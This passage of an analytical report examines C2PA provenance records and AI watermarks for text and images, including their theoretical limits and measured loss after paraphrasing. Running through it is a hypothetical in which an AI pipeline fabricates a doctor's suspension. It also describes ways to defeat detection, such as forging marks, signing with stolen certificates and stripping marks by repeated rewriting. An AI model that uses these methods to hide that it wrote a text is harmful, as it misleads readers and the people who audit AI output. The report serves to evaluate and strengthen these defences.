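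Part of the difficulty is that the standard lets signatures outlast their certificates, so that an honest photograph does not become worthless when the certificate expires. It uses trusted time-stamps to show that the certificate was good at the time of signing. In an older security document, C2PA states that manifests can remain valid indefinitely, even after the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. The same document allows revocation to cover signatures from a particular period, but this only works if validators look up the revocation and apply it. A regulator that orders platforms to display provenance would therefore also need to make them check for revocations and apply them. Blanket revocation would also withdraw support from honest photographs that the same cameras signed.

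### When the metadata and the watermark disagree

A record can also be false by omission. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with AI and watermarked them all. They then signed copies with a manifest that described an ordinary edit and did not mention AI. The signature passed its check, and the watermark detector correctly identified the same picture as synthetic. Neither check uses the other's result, so anyone who relies on the manifest alone is misled.

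Nemecek and colleagues sort files into four groups by whether they have a valid manifest and whether they have an AI watermark. A file with both needs a further check, because the manifest may disclose the use of AI or omit it. They propose reading the two signals together. This joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

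The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew which detector to use, which a newspaper usually would not know. They also signed with a certificate they had issued to themselves. Under C2PA's categories, such a file should be rated "valid" but not "trusted", which would have given a careful reader some warning. Nemecek and colleagues respond that the weakness is the omission, which an attacker could also make with a commercially trusted certificate.

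Their main recommendation still seems right, and it is easy to follow where a validator already has access to both signals. But when the signals conflict, the validator can't tell from the conflict alone which one is wrong. People can forge watermarks and add them to real photographs, so if a platform automatically treated the watermark as correct, they would have a new way to discredit genuine pictures.

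### Microsoft's study of what validators can confirm

Young and colleagues looked at a wider range of failures. Over several months in 2025, Microsoft brought together its own specialists in security, AI, policy and other fields to examine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint here is an approximate hash that changes little when the content is slightly altered, so a service can match an altered picture against a database. The study mostly analysed these methods on paper rather than testing them on real files. It assumed favourable conditions, in which a cloud service generates and signs the content, uses all three methods and stores cross-references between them.

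Young and colleagues then listed the results a validator might get after various attacks and errors. A manifest can be present with a matching hash, present with the wrong hash, or missing. Watermarks and fingerprints have five possible results each, including a match that points to a missing record. They identified 60 combinations and assigned each to one of five verdicts, from invalid to fully validated. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly.

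The combinations are not equally likely, so it doesn't follow that a third of files can be confirmed. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no useful result until more tools use the standard.

The study also describes "reversal attacks", which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. In one example, an attacker takes a real photograph and uses an AI tool to erase or fill in a trivial detail. The tool signs the result and correctly records that AI modified it. A crude validator then labels the picture as AI-generated or modified, and viewers may dismiss the whole scene. Suppose the doctor publishes a photograph of her current licence to defend herself. Someone could use AI to alter a patch of the wall behind it, circulate that version, and point to the accurate label as proof that she faked the licence. The study proposes showing a thumbnail of the original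 and marking the area that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. This works well for people who open the details, but those who only see a two-letter icon in a feed will probably miss it.

In another example, the attacker removes the marks from an AI-generated image and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. The defence depends on somebody noticing the theft and updating the trust list. A third attack needs no signature, because many cameras write the date and place into ordinary metadata that anyone can edit. Young and colleagues fear that California's rules for platforms, which refer to widely adopted specifications, could lead platforms to display this insecure information alongside signed records.

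They are particularly doubtful about signing on personal computers, because the owner of a computer can usually replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones offer better protection, and secure hardware can help in cameras. Recent versions of the standard let certificates reflect these differences in security. Microsoft sells cloud services, so it benefits commercially from a conclusion that favours signing in the cloud, but the Nikon case supports the concern about devices. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

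### Recovering lost records

Defenders of the standard can reply that the five-hop calculation counts only the copy of the record inside the file. With what C2PA calls durable credentials, a tool also stores the manifest in an online repository and hides an identifier in the picture as a watermark. If a platform strips the metadata, a validator can look up the manifest using the identifier, or a fingerprint of the picture as a fallback. If these methods recovered half of the lost records in the example, the share of copies with a usable record would rise from about 33% to 66%.

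The repository can also expose a replaced record. C2PA describes a journalist who films civil unrest and signs the video. Years later, somebody removes her manifest, adds a new one and presents the footage as recent. A news producer looks up the video's fingerprint, finds the earlier manifest and sees from its time-stamp that the footage is old. The validator can also guard against watermarks copied from another picture by comparing the fingerprint of the picture being checked with the one in the stored manifest.

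Durable credentials depend on somebody storing the manifest and keeping the repository searchable, and C2PA makes both optional for the creator. After a screenshot or a change of resolution, a watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash won't match, so the result falls short of Microsoft's strict definition of high confidence. Young and colleagues would generally show such results to forensic investigators but not to the public. C2PA's guidance would let ordinary readers see the possible match and compare the pictures themselves.

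For the doctor's portrait, C2PA's approach seems better. A patient can tell at a glance that two portraits are the same, and she would learn that the picture in the newspaper came from a chatbot. Microsoft's caution makes more sense for a document or a crowd scene, where a reader would easily miss a tiny edit that can change the meaning.

### Signing authentic material

Another defence of the standard is that its main purpose is to help people show where their own content came from, not to catch fakes. People who want to be believed have good reason to keep their records intact, even though forgers can remove theirs. Young and colleagues argue that "certifying reality itself" must become a priority as synthetic media grows. *Content Credentials*, published by the UK's Government Communications in October 2026, describes a trial in which the government signed its own material.

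Camera makers are also trying to ensure that a photo with a genuine signature shows a real scene. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs the pixel data at the sensor and processes the picture in Apple's cloud. The mode uses Apple's own signature rather than C2PA's system. Developers soon objected that a user could photograph a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this with a 3D check that the subject was not a flat image, though as of December 2026 the service covers only still pictures.

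Signing authentic material would help the doctor only if the right organisation did it. A signed photograph of her at work wouldn't refute a claim that the medical board has suspended her. If the board issued every suspension notice as a signed PDF and said so publicly, the journalist could ask for the signed notice before publishing, and its absence would be evidence against the story.

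## How watermarks work and what theory says about their limits

A watermark is a signal in the pixels or words themselves, so unlike signed metadata, it can survive when somebody takes a screenshot of a picture or copies a sentence from a chat window. It is therefore the only machine-readable mark that could stay with the accusation against the doctor as people copy it from a chatbot's answer into a post and then into an article. Researchers have proved several limits on how much of the signal can last, but how each proof applies in practice depends heavily on its assumptions.

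### The red-green watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known text watermark. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Just before each pick, a program combines the preceding token with a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. Because the lists depend on the preceding token, any given word is green in some places and red in others. Readers don't notice the watermark.

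The detector doesn't need the model. With the text and the key, it can rebuild the lists, count the green tokens and calculate

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)),

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce.

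Suppose a text has 300 tokens, g is 0.25, and 37.4% of the tokens are green. That is about 112 green tokens, compared with the 75 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(300 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 7.5, so z is 37.2 / 7.5, or about 5. A text written without the key would score this high roughly once in three million times.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In their test on news-style passages of 200 tokens from a small model, 98.4% of the watermarked passages exceeded this threshold. At that false positive rate, a platform that scanned 100 million human posts a day would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them.

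Longer texts are easier to detect because z grows with the square root of T. With the same 37.4% share of green tokens, a 50-token post scores about 2, which roughly one unmarked text in 50 would also reach. Scoring 4 takes about 195 tokens. If only half the tokens still follow the pattern, the surplus of green tokens halves and the text has to be four times as long, about 780 tokens. Each edit can affect the score at two tokens, because changing one token also alters the lists for the next. A long text can still remain detectable after many scattered edits. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that in a 1,000-token text made up entirely of green tokens, with g at one half, even the 200 most damaging changes would leave z at about 6.3.

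The watermark also works only where the model has a real choice of next token. After "Barack", the next token is almost certainly "Obama", and a small bonus for green tokens won't change that. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call such passages low-entropy, and most of the texts their detector missed were of this kind. Once the model has started on the false claim about the doctor, her name, the name of the medical board and the word "suspended" are close to fixed, so the most damaging words probably carry the least signal, and a detector would have to rely on the surrounding words.

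### Watermarks in use

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, uses a tournament instead of a bonus for green tokens. It draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, gives them random-looking scores that depend on the key and the preceding tokens, and compares them in pairs over several rounds. The winner goes into the text, and the detector later checks whether the tokens score higher than chance would predict. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence afterwards. When Google served marked text to some Gemini users, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from those for unmarked text.

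These methods rely on the preceding tokens, but a diffusion language model can fill in words in any order, so it may generate a word before the preceding one exists. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, adapted the red-green method to such models by averaging over the words that might fill the gaps. They detected more than 99% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

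Images have no vocabulary to split, so they need other kinds of watermark. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and refines it into a picture. One type of watermark sets the signs (plus or minus) of the numbers in that noise to match a secret pattern, and the detector runs the process approximately backwards to recover the signs. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) examines a version with 16,384 such numbers. The detector recovers the right sign for about 90% of them when nobody has edited the picture. SynthID's image version works on the finished picture, where one neural network makes tiny adjustments to the pixels and another looks for them. Both methods have far more room for a signal in the doctor's portrait than a text watermark has in a paragraph about her.

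Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 Claude models, and the marks apply worldwide. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. OpenAI puts SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata in its images.

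OpenAI developed its own text watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company announced it in October for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU and as an option for developers everywhere. On psychology texts, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics. A 1% false positive rate is more than 300 times the rate at Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold. If 10 out of 1,000 200-token psychology passages came from ChatGPT, the detector would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 10. OpenAI's announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

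A watermark identifies the last model that chose the words, which may not be the model that produced the claims. Anthropic marks translations because Claude chooses every word in them, although the EU guidelines don't require this. If the second model in the doctor's pipeline is Claude, its translation will carry Claude's mark even though another company's model made up the suspension. A detector could then show that AI was involved, but anyone who used the result to trace the accusation would trace it to the model that translated it.

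### How different machine text is from human text

Sadasivan and colleagues proved an early limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). It applies to every detector, whether or not it uses a watermark. They measure the difference between human and machine text by the total variation distance, D. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. They measure a detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. A coin toss scores 0.5. They prove that

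AUROC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2.

If D is 0.5, the best possible detector scores 0.875. If D is 0.1, it scores at most 0.595, which is little better than guessing. As models get better at imitating people, D shrinks and detection gets harder.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that D depends on how much text the detector sees. If the two sources differ at all, the distance between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, so enough text from the same source makes detection possible again. Both results are correct, and they are compatible because the first limits what anyone can learn from a given amount of text. Fifty posts from one automated account are roughly independent samples from the same source. The doctor's patients have one short paragraph that several systems and people have changed,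 so the reply is more useful for exposing a bot account than for checking a single claim.

A watermark deliberately increases D. Marked text can look ordinary to someone without the key yet very different from human text to someone who has it, so the bound need not prevent detection of fresh output. It does limit detection once an unmarked model rewrites the text. Sadasivan and colleagues show that the detector's chance of flagging the model's rewrite can exceed its chance of flagging a person's rewrite of the same passage by at most the distance between the two kinds of rewrite. If the model rewrites as people do, the detector must either miss many of the model's rewrites or wrongly flag many human ones.

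Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculate when a longer text can make up for editing. They assume that as the text's length, n tokens, grows, the share of tokens that still follow the key shrinks in proportion to n^(−p). The model's freedom of choice, measured as one minus the probability of the most likely token, shrinks in proportion to n^(−q). For Gumbel-max, an older watermark in which the key fully determines each token, detection is possible whenever 2p + q < 1. TextGrain keeps some real randomness so that the same prompt can produce different answers, and detecting it in its basic setting requires p + q < 1/2.

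When q is zero, both conditions reduce to p < 1/2, so the surviving share must shrink more slowly than 1/√n, the same square root as in the z-score. In predictable text, textGrain fails earlier than Gumbel-max. With p and q both at 0.3, a detector can still find a Gumbel-max mark, but no detector can find a textGrain one. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute this weakness to how textGrain builds its mark, because another method they constructed, which retains randomness, does better. Their results describe what happens as texts become very long, so they are little help in predicting whether OpenAI's detector will work on a particular 300-word article.

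### An editor who can judge quality

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) calls a watermark strong if nobody can erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. It proves that no strong watermark can exist if an editor can do two things. The first is to tell whether a changed output is still as good an answer to the prompt. The second is to make small changes that usually preserve quality and, when repeated, can reach most of the other good answers. The editor doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking method.

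A person could have written any of the good answers to a prompt, so a detector with few false positives has to treat nearly all of them as unmarked. Only a small share of good answers can then count as marked, and an editor who keeps making changes that keep the answer good will eventually reach an unmarked one.

As Francati and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that the mark eventually disappears, but not at what point. A watermark can still survive a defined set of ordinary edits, be slow or expensive to remove, and identify text from the many people who never try to remove it. The theorem's assumptions can also fail, for example when someone who knows no medicine can't tell whether an edit has made a clinical summary wrong. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, because a model can do both the judging and the editing. This seems right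 for ordinary prose.

The translation model in the doctor's pipeline replaces every word of the text in one step. The first model's watermark has to survive this even though nobody is trying to remove it.

### How much of the signal can change

*Watermarks in the Sand* gives no numerical limit, but Francati and colleagues, three of whom also worked on it, do. They treat the hidden signal as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size q, and prove that there is a critical rate of change,

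α* = 1 − 1/q.

No watermark can be both sound and robust if an editor may change symbols independently of one another at a rate that exceeds a critical rate, α*, by any fixed margin. A watermark is sound if, for a randomly chosen key, the detector has a negligible chance of flagging any given unmarked string. It is robust if the detector has a negligible chance of missing a watermarked string that the editor has changed. When each symbol is 0 or 1, α* is one half.

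To see why, imagine an editor who replaces every symbol with a random one. Each symbol keeps its old value with probability 1/q, so about 1 − 1/q of the symbols change. The result is random noise with no trace of the original. A robust detector would have to flag it because it started as a marked string, but a sound detector must not flag it because an unmarked string could have produced the same noise. Even a detector that is allowed to wrongly flag unmarked strings half the time will miss nearly half of the scrambled ones.

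The limit is exact, because for any rate below α*, Francati and colleagues construct a code that is sound and robust once the string is long enough. Christ and Gunn (2024) had already designed pseudorandom codes, which hide the signal from anyone without the key and tolerate independent changes to just under half the bits. The theorem shows that no watermark of this type can tolerate more.

The theorem counts symbols in the hidden signal, so it does not imply that a text watermark fails once half the words have changed. If each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary counts as a symbol, α* is 99.998%, and the theorem rules out almost nothing. The limit is one half when the signal is a string of bits, like the signs of the numbers in the image generator's noise. A small visible change can flip many of those bits. Francati and colleagues found one routine edit that reversed nearly half the signs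 while the picture looked the same, even though the watermark had remained detectable after blur, noise and heavy compression.

The theorem also rules out only a guarantee that detection will survive every independent edit at a given rate. A detector could still easily recognise a string in which every bit had been flipped, for example. And real editors don't change symbols independently. A journalist who cuts a paragraph removes a block of the signal and leaves the rest intact.

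### Forged marks and secret detectors

A forged mark makes a detector report that a company's system produced something it didn't. One way to forge a mark is to study many marked outputs and learn the pattern. A European Commission (2026) study of text marking counts the difficulty of learning and forging a mark as part of reliability, one of the qualities the AI Act requires. Designers can make the pattern harder to learn by having each token choice depend on more of the preceding tokens, but this makes the mark less robust because a single edit then disrupts more of the positions after it.

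A watermark can mislead without being forged, because one that survives small edits also survives an edit that reverses the meaning. Suppose a chatbot correctly wrote a page saying that the medical board had cleared a doctor, and somebody changed "cleared" to "suspended". The detector would still find the chatbot's mark, and the provider would appear to have produced the accusation. Anthropic warns that people may have changed marked content after Claude processed it, and that a mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A mark on the page is therefore weak evidence against the provider.

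Preventing forgery also affects who can check for marks. In the red-green method, the same key creates and detects the mark, so publishing the key would show everyone which words are green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a company can keep the key private and let others submit texts to its detector, but people who can query the detector often enough can still learn something about the pattern. If a regulator requires that every reader have a detector, the mark will therefore be easier to forge and remove.

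Digital signatures offer a partial solution. Francati and colleagues mention a scheme that hides a signature in the text, so that anyone can check the mark without being able to create one. It works as long as a small stretch of the generated text remains unmodified, so the mark might survive quotation but would not survive translation.

For now, companies restrict access to their text detectors. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists and fact-checkers, and to some businesses. OpenAI's tools for checking images and audio are public. One of the doctor's patients could therefore check the portrait but not the written accusation.

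Outsiders without access to a detector find it hard to confirm even that a company watermarks its text. Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do this with Claude in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, using only prompts and responses. A published test found no watermark in any of ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic states that this model has one.

A redesigned test found a clear effect on Fable and none on two models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusal rate varied between test conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the plan fixed in advance. An unmarked open model also showed an effect of the same size. When Anthropic later marked the two comparison models, one began to show the effect without refusing any requests, which is evidence that the test was detecting a real watermark. A regulator who wants to verify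 that a provider is marking its text would do much better to demand access to the detector than to rely on tests like this one.

### Content that never had a mark

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it on their own computer. The watermarks described above are part of the program that picks each word, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Developers can instead train the model itself to produce marked text, but further training may weaken the mark, and Gloaguen and colleagues list open-source models among the remaining concerns in watermark design. Text from an open-weight model can therefore be unmarked, apart from faint traces that the model may pick up from marked training data.

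A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a large collection of texts came from AI, 60% of those came from marked models, and a detector finds 80% of the marks with a false positive rate of 1%. A text in which the detector finds no mark still has about a 34% chance of having come from AI. If the only alternatives are a person and an unmarked model, the detector is equally likely to find nothing in either case, so its result doesn't change the odds.

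Anthropic lists other reasons why even Claude's own text may show no mark, including short passages, heavy editing and mixing with other writing. If the model that made up the doctor's suspension was running on somebody's own computer without a watermark, every company's detector could work perfectly and still find nothing. That result would give an editor no evidence that a person wrote the story, because the detectors would find nothing whether it came from a person or from that model.

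## What remains of a watermark after other models change the output

The proofs about watermarks show that a persistent editor can remove one, but not how much of it remains after one ordinary request to simplify a text. Several groups measured this in 2026. Most text watermarks lose most of their signal the first time another model rewrites the text. Image watermarks generally survive compression and blurring, but some AI editors erase most of them.

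### Five rewrites in a row

In *Chainwash*, Ameen, Islam and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring a pipeline like the doctor's. They generated 1,605 texts of about 300 tokens with a diffusion language model, using Gloaguen and colleagues' red-green watermark at a weaker setting. Four other models then rewrote each text in five styles: a paraphrase, a more conversational version, a simpler version, an academic version, and a summary that the model expanded again. Each chain repeated the same kind of rewrite up to five times, which produced 160,500 rewritten texts. None of the rewriting models had the key or access to the detector.

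Ameen and colleagues describe this as an attack, but people make the same requests every day without knowing that a text has a watermark. The results therefore also show how ordinary pipelines affect a watermark.

The detector found the watermark in 87.9% of the texts before any rewriting. After one rewrite, the rate fell to between 14% and 41%, depending on the model and the style. After five, it averaged in the low teens, and in the most damaging settings it was 4.86%. The detection threshold is set so that about 5% of unmarked texts are also flagged, so 4.86% is about the rate expected for texts that never had a watermark.

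The type of request affected how much of the watermark survived more than the size of the model did. After Google's Gemma made the texts more conversational five times, the detector still flagged about a third of them, but after Gemma paraphrased them five times, the rate fell to chance. A model with 1.5 billion parameters often removed as much of the signal as one with 7 billion. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning, with an average similarity score of 0.86 after five rewrites, where 1 is a perfect match. A program calculated that score and could easily have missed a small but important change, such as "cleared" becoming "suspended".

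The experiment covers only one model and one watermark, but other methods also do badly after a single rewrite. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for models that send each token through a few specialised sub-networks. Paraphrasing cut detection to 35% on one such model and 57% on another, with at most 1.1% false positives. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tests several watermarks, including Google's SynthID. The detector found SynthID's mark in 59 texts, but after a paraphrase it missed the mark in 58 of them. That figure needs some caution because the same experiment detected two other watermarks in only 30% and 17% of their texts before any paraphrasing, so its setup was probably much weaker than a company's.

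### How much signal is left

Ameen and colleagues' average scores show where the loss happens. By chance, 25% of the tokens in a text would be green. In the fresh texts 37.4% were green, a surplus of 0.124. The surplus fell to 0.032 after one rewrite, 0.024 after two, 0.019 after three and 0.017 after five. For a text of 300 tokens, the z-score (the number of standard deviations above chance) is

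z = surplus × √300 / √(0.25 × 0.75) = 40 × surplus.

The average z therefore falls from about 5.0 to 1.3 after one rewrite and 0.7 after five. The detector flags a text at 1.645.

A longer text can make up for some of the loss, because z grows with the square root of the length. The average z reaches 1.645 at a length of

T = (1.645 × 0.433 / surplus)²,

where 0.433 is √(0.25 × 0.75). That comes to about 33 tokens for fresh text, 500 after one rewrite and 1,750 after five. Even at these lengths the detector would miss roughly half the texts, since about half score below the average. At the stricter threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest, the lengths are about 2,900 tokens after one rewrite and 10,000 after five.

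These lengths are rough because the formula treats tokens as independent draws and assumes every text keeps the same surplus. If every fresh text had kept the average surplus, the detector would have flagged nearly all of them instead of 88%. A rewriting model also tends to keep or replace whole phrases, so real scores vary more than the formula predicts.

The first hop removes 74% of the original surplus, and the next four together remove only another 12%. About 14% remains after five hops, whereas about 0.1% would remain if each hop removed 74% of what was left. Some phrases probably survive every rewrite because there is little reason to change them. One rewriting step therefore weakens a text watermark nearly as much as five. However, each chain in the experiment used one model and one style throughout, and a mixed pipeline like the doctor's might remove more.

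If the accusation against the doctor is 100 tokens long, the same surpluses would give it an average z of about 2.9 before any changes and 0.7 after one paraphrase. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a review of the evidence on text marking under the AI Act, concludes that watermarks in the choice of tokens do not survive translation. The first model's mark is therefore very likely gone by the time the agent posts the story, even though nobody tried to remove it.

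### Why a good AUC can hide a poor detector

Some watermarks appear to hold up much better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies marks that a model adds when instructed to in its input, for instance by favouring words that begin with certain letters. Liu and colleagues trained an open model to follow three kinds of instruction. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the detection AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.87. People other than the provider can add such a mark. The machine-learning conference ICML used a similar method in 2026 to identify 795 peer reviews, about 1% of the total, as AI-generated.

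AUC is the AUROC measure used earlier, which is the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. It summarises performance across all thresholds, including those that would wrongly flag half of all human writing. A platform or a court can only use thresholds with very few false positives, and at those thresholds the same detector may find very little of the marked text.

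Kim, An and Han (2026), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands*, report both the AUC and the detection rate for a stronger setting of the watermark that Ameen and colleagues tested. At a threshold where the detector flagged 1% of unmarked texts, it flagged 96.3% of fresh marked texts, and 86.7% after a fifth of the tokens were deleted at random. After one paraphrase by a larger model, it flagged 8.5%, although the AUC was 0.71. Across all the watermarks they compared, the AUC after a paraphrase ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 and the detection rate from 2.2% to 8.5%.

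A simple model explains the gap. Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of the same width. An AUC of 0.71 then means that marked texts score about 0.8 standard deviations higher on average. To flag only 1% of unmarked texts, the detector must set its threshold 2.3 standard deviations above their average score. That is still 1.5 standard deviations above the average for marked texts, so only about 6% of them reach it. With an AUC of 0.85, the detector would find about 20% of marked texts. To find 90%, it would need an AUC of about 0.995.

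Liu and colleagues' watermark does better than this model predicts, but much worse than one might expect from its AUC. At a 1% false positive rate, 37% to 55% of the marked texts went undetected after one plain paraphrase. The AUC rose between the first and second paraphrase for two of the three instructions, so small differences between rounds are probably noise. When a program translated the texts into French and back, the AUC stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. That is encouraging for text that returns to its original language, but the doctor's story stays in the second language.

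*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpenMark, a method for training a watermark into the weights of an open model. The detector found 92% of fresh texts at a 1% false positive rate. After a specialised paraphrasing program rewrote the texts, the AUC was 0.90 or 0.87, depending on whether the program also reordered the content. But after a general-purpose model paraphrased them, the detector found only 32%, and after three rounds 17%. Training the marked model for another 1,500 steps on mathematical data also reduced detection of its fresh output to 17%.

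Xue and colleagues also show that a threshold set for one text length can produce too many false positives at another. On a smaller model, the same threshold wrongly flagged 0.2% of human texts at 200 tokens, 8.2% at 50 and 22.4% at 25. A platform that applied one threshold to both articles and short posts would wrongly accuse many people of using AI when they had written a sentence or two themselves.

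### A mark in the meaning

The most durable text watermark in recent tests, *SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026), works on whole sentences. It uses a program to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the sentence's meaning. A secret key sets a direction in the space of these numbers. The language model drafts 64 candidates for each sentence, and SemField keeps the one that moves the sum of the document's embeddings furthest in that direction. The detector recalculates the sum and measures how far it points in the secret direction. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so it changes the sum only a little, and reordering the sentences doesn't change it at all.

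At a 1% false positive rate, the two versions of SemField detected an average of 88% to 90% of texts across fresh text and four paraphrasing methods. The best competing method on each model detected 78% to 82%. The average includes fresh text, so the rate for paraphrased text alone is probably somewhat lower.

This is strong evidence that a text watermark can survive paraphrasing, but it comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and drafting 64 sentences to keep one would take a great deal of computation with a large commercial model. A two- or three-sentence accusation also gives the method few choices in which to build up a signal. Whether the mark survives translation would depend on whether the program gives a French sentence nearly the same numbers as its English original.

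### How often a flag is right

The detection rate alone doesn't show how much to trust a flag. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, of which AI wrote 1,000 with the watermark from the *Chainwash* experiment and people wrote the rest. With a 5% false positive rate, the detector wrongly flags 450 human posts. If no other model has changed the AI posts, it correctly flags 879 of them, so about 66% of its flags are correct.

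If another model has rewritten each AI post once, the detector correctly flags only 140 to 410 posts and still wrongly flags 450, so 24% to 48% of its flags are correct. After five rewrites in the most damaging settings, about 10% are correct, which is no better than picking posts at random.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more AI posts. With Kim and colleagues' rates after one paraphrase, the detector would correctly flag 85 of the 1,000 AI posts and miss the other 915. It would also wrongly flag 90 human posts, so only about half of its flags would be right. Kim and colleagues advise against acting on a single detection without other evidence. The figures would be worse on a real platform because many AI posts come from models that never added a watermark.

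### Text from people and machines

The journalist's article mixes her own words with the agent's. Suppose she pastes in 300 tokens of fresh marked text unchanged, and the whole article has 1,200 tokens. The passage alone has about 37 more green tokens than expected by chance, which gives a z of about 5. Over the whole article, those 37 extra tokens are compared with the random variation of a text four times as long, and z falls to 2.5. If she pastes only 100 tokens, z is about 0.8, and the detector would probably miss the passage even though she copied it word for word.

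For edited text, *ByteMark* (2026) suggests that a detector instead slide a window along the article and report the highest score it finds. But each extra window gives human writing another chance to score high by accident, so the detector needs a higher threshold.

The opposite case, in which a person writes a text and a model polishes it, is harder to interpret. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that a detector's false positive rate applies to text without any watermark, and polished text is neither clearly watermarked nor clearly unwatermarked. Published error rates for such text are sparse, and it isn't clear what would count as an error. If a chatbot corrected the journalist's grammar and left a detectable mark, the mark would correctly indicate that AI chose some of the words, but a reader who concluded that AI had written the article would be wrong. The EU's guidelines exempt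 this kind of standard editing from the marking duty, so a mark could appear on text that the law doesn't require anyone to mark.

### Pictures and sound after editing

Image watermarks survive ordinary handling much better, but an editor that rebuilds the picture can erase them. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three image watermarks against AI editors that follow written instructions, measuring detection at a 1% false positive rate. An older editor, DiffusionCLIP, left 95% to 100% of the marks detectable. When instructed to change the type of scene, the newer FLUX.1 Kontext left only 16% to 24% detectable in pictures of bedrooms and 34% to 42% in pictures of churches. When instructed to change the style or lighting of general photographs, or to add an object, it left 61% to 75% detectable.

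Wu and colleagues then tried to recover the lost marks by retraining two of the detectors on edited pictures. Even with 3,200 examples, detection hardly improved, which suggests that the editor had removed the information itself. Retraining the editor, FLUX, to preserve watermarks worked far better. Between 97.8% and 100% of watermarks survived, and in most settings the edited pictures looked almost the same as before. The retrained editor kept whatever message a picture carried, and it rarely made an unmarked picture look marked. Each test set had only 30 pictures, but the improvement was far too large to be due to chance.

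Under this approach, the company that edits the picture, rather than the company that adds the watermark, has to make sure the mark survives. The editing company needs the watermark's detector during training, though not afterwards, so it would need the cooperation of every company whose marks it wanted to keep. The Code of Practice commits signatories to preserve other companies' metadata, but not their watermarks.

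On pictures from the retrained editor, two of the three watermarks stayed detectable at least 97.8% of the time after JPEG compression, blurring, resizing or added noise. A good image watermark should usually survive a screenshot too, since a screenshot mostly resizes and recompresses the picture. The detector in Nemecek and colleagues' experiment also still worked on simulated screenshots. The doctor's portrait is therefore much more likely to reach her patients with a working watermark than the text beside it, though that could change if someone uses an AI editor to place her outside a hospital.

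Audio watermarks probably follow the same pattern. If a program transcribes a voice recording of the accusation, the transcript keeps none of the watermark, because the watermark is in the sound and not in the words. A model that repeats the recording in another voice creates a new sound wave, much as FLUX rebuilds a picture, and nothing requires the new wave to contain the signal hidden in the old one.

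### Several marks in one picture

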